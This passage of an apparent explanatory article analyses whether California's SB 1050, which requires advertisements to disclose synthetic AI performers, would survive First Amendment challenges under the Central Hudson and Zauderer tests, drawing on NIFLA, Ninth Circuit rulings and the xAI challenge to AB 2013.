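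None of this settles TechNet's argument about **label fatigue**, that consumers who see labels everywhere learn to ignore the ones that matter. TechNet wrote that courts had recognized the problem, but named no case. The worry is plausible, and even McKinnor, while arguing for a label, recalled how her own campaign commercials rush through the line about who paid for them, ending her sentence with "blah blah blah". But fatigue builds up over hundreds of exposures, so an experiment that shows people a few advertisements cannot measure it. Its extent will depend on how many advertisers use synthetic performers. The final text does leave out cartoons and most background figures, which were among TechNet's examples of pointless labels.

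### Two tests for commercial speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that dictates what someone must say usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Commercial speech gets less protection, and SB 1050 applies only to advertisements, which makes it easier for California to defend. California lacked that advantage in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social networks report how they moderate topics such as hate speech.

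Within commercial speech there are two main tests. The more demanding one comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. A court asks four questions:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the state can ban it.
2. Does the state have a substantial interest?
3. Does the law directly advance that interest?
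4. Is the law more extensive than necessary?

Patack relied on this test when she told legislators that SB 1050 was too broad because it covers advertisements that mislead nobody. Her objection concerns the fourth question, since a narrower law could have covered only misleading advertisements. The third question can be just as hard for a state to answer. In *Junior Sports Magazines, Inc. v. Bonta* (Lee and VanDyke, 2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's ban on advertising guns in ways that attract minors, largely because the state had little evidence that the ban would work.

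The easier test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that information. Under the test, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that an advertiser loses little by adding a fact. It also did not require Ohio to survey the public, because the risk of deception was obvious.

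### Which test applies to SB 1050

California would want a court to apply *Zauderer*, which the Ninth Circuit has often read broadly. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, although nobody had accused the shops of deceiving anyone. Some judges and businesses would limit *Zauderer* to laws that correct deception. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) calls that a minority position, but one that could put many labeling laws in doubt if it spread.

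The AI company xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data, illustrates the risk. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has made limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also said that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

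SB 1050 is closer to the original *Zauderer* case than AB 2013 is, because it governs advertisements and the Legislature has tied it to deception. But a judge who followed Bernal would have to ask, as a constitutional matter, whether synthetic performers actually mislead people, a question that legislators left out of the statute.

The answer could vary by advertisement. For the acne cream, the risk of deception is as obvious as it was in Ohio. For the umbrella, the state would have to argue that a false belief about the performer is enough. A challenger could cite a 1996 decision by the federal appeals court in New York, which blocked Vermont from requiring a label on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone because Vermont's main interest was satisfying consumers' wish to know. That decision does not bind courts in California. The facts also differ in a way that helps California, because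 a realistic performer gives the impression of a human being, while a milk carton gives no impression of how the cows were treated.

### Whether the label is factual, uncontroversial and light

Even under *Zauderer*, California must meet each part of the test. Whether a performer is synthetic is normally a matter of fact, not opinion.

The "uncontroversial" requirement became harder to meet after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post notices. Licensed centers had to tell clients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion, a topic the Court called anything but uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagree about the risk.

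The better view is that a fact does not become controversial just because people argue about what it means, though an advertiser could argue that the label draws it into the controversy over replacing actors with AI. In the Berkeley case, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the rule forced shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. Disclosing that a performer is synthetic does not require an advertiser to take a side on whether actors should be replaced. The acrylamide and glyphosate warnings failed because the underlying claim was in dispute, whereas an advertiser normally knows whether it generated the performer in its ad.

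The part of *NIFLA* about unlicensed centers may matter more. California required these centers to state that they were unlicensed, and the Court rejected that notice too, even though it was factual. The Court found that California had shown only a hypothetical harm. It also found the burden too heavy, because a billboard with a two-word slogan would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit likewise blocked a San Francisco health warning that had to fill 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks.

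SB 1050's notice is far less burdensome. Its model phrases have five and six words, and the law doesn't specify a minimum size, a language or a position. The legislative record contains less evidence of harm. It includes the acne cream example, some well-paid virtual influencers and many statements that consumers deserve to know, but no measured harm to a buyer. California could add the detection studies in court and argue that the risk is self-evident.

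### How legislators prepared for a challenge

The drafters clearly had these tests in mind. In April the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee warned that the bill "could face a constitutional challenge" and set out the *Zauderer* standard. The findings use the phrases "substantial interest," from *Central Hudson*, and "purely factual," from *Zauderer*. A judge will give the findings some weight but will decide the constitutional questions independently.

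The limits on scope matter more in practice. Section 17610(d) rules out any reading that would restrict synthetic content or regulate what an advertisement says beyond the required disclosure. The exemption for expressive works covers most trailers, which are partly commercial speech and partly art. The June amendments reduced the burden by removing the rule about where the notice must appear. According to GovBuddy's text, subdivision (g) allows a court that finds one "provision or its application" invalid to leave the rest in force.

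That clause could prove useful, because some parts of the law look more exposed than others:

- **Very short audio advertisements.** A spoken notice can take up half of a six-second spot, which is the nearest SB 1050 comes to the burdens in *NIFLA* and the San Francisco case.
- **Figures who only illustrate the pitch.** A sleepless man in a mattress commercial makes no claim, so the state's interest in labeling him is mostly curiosity.
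- **The gaps in coverage.** Lifelike computer animation and licensed copies of stars can mislead viewers in the same way, but need no label. A challenger could argue that a state truly worried about deception would have included them. California's answer is that it may deal with one part of a problem at a time, and that consent laws already cover copies.

The jobs argument could also make SB 1050 harder to defend in court. In the xAI case, the company quoted a union federation's remarks as evidence that AB 2013 had a hidden purpose, but Bernal gave them little weight because they came from a supporter and not from a legislator or the statute. Advertisers challenging SB 1050 could quote its author, Senator Ashby, who told both Senate committees that undisclosed synthetic performers threaten the state's "entertainment workforce", though she also cited consumer deception. A second motive does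 not invalidate a law if the first is sound, but it gives a judge reason to examine more closely whether the first is real.

### Challenges so far

No lawsuit against SB 1050 has been reported so far. The most likely plaintiffs are the three national trade groups that opposed the bill outright: the American Advertising Federation, the American Association of Advertising Agencies and the Association of National Advertisers. MediaPost reported that the industry complained of "severe burdens" on commercial speech. A notice of five or six words seems unlikely to be a severe burden except in the shortest spots, unless the industry means the lost sales or the penalties.

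Other cases may settle the main questions first. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a case over AB 2013, California's data disclosure law. The state's Attorney General argued there in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Supporters of AB 2013 compare its disclosures to ingredient labels and want the court to apply *Zauderer* (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). If the court limited *Zauderer* to deception, SB 1050 could still survive, but California would have to prove much more about how viewers respond to synthetic performers.

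The Supreme Court may also decide whether a state can justify a reporting requirement by its aim of correcting "information asymmetries" about a product, the question raised in *PhRMA v. O'Day*, a petition from the Ninth Circuit (SCOTUSblog, 2026). On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's view. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75% of the cases in which it makes such a request. If the Court rejects that justification, the argument that viewers simply deserve to know would be much harder to make.

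A third case is less comparable. In October the trade group NetChoice asked a federal court to strike down California's mental health warnings for social media, arguing that they would make platforms a "mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Those warnings concern a disputed effect on users' health, while SB 1050 only requires an advertiser to disclose that its own commercial uses a synthetic performer. California could therefore lose the NetChoice case and still defend the label.
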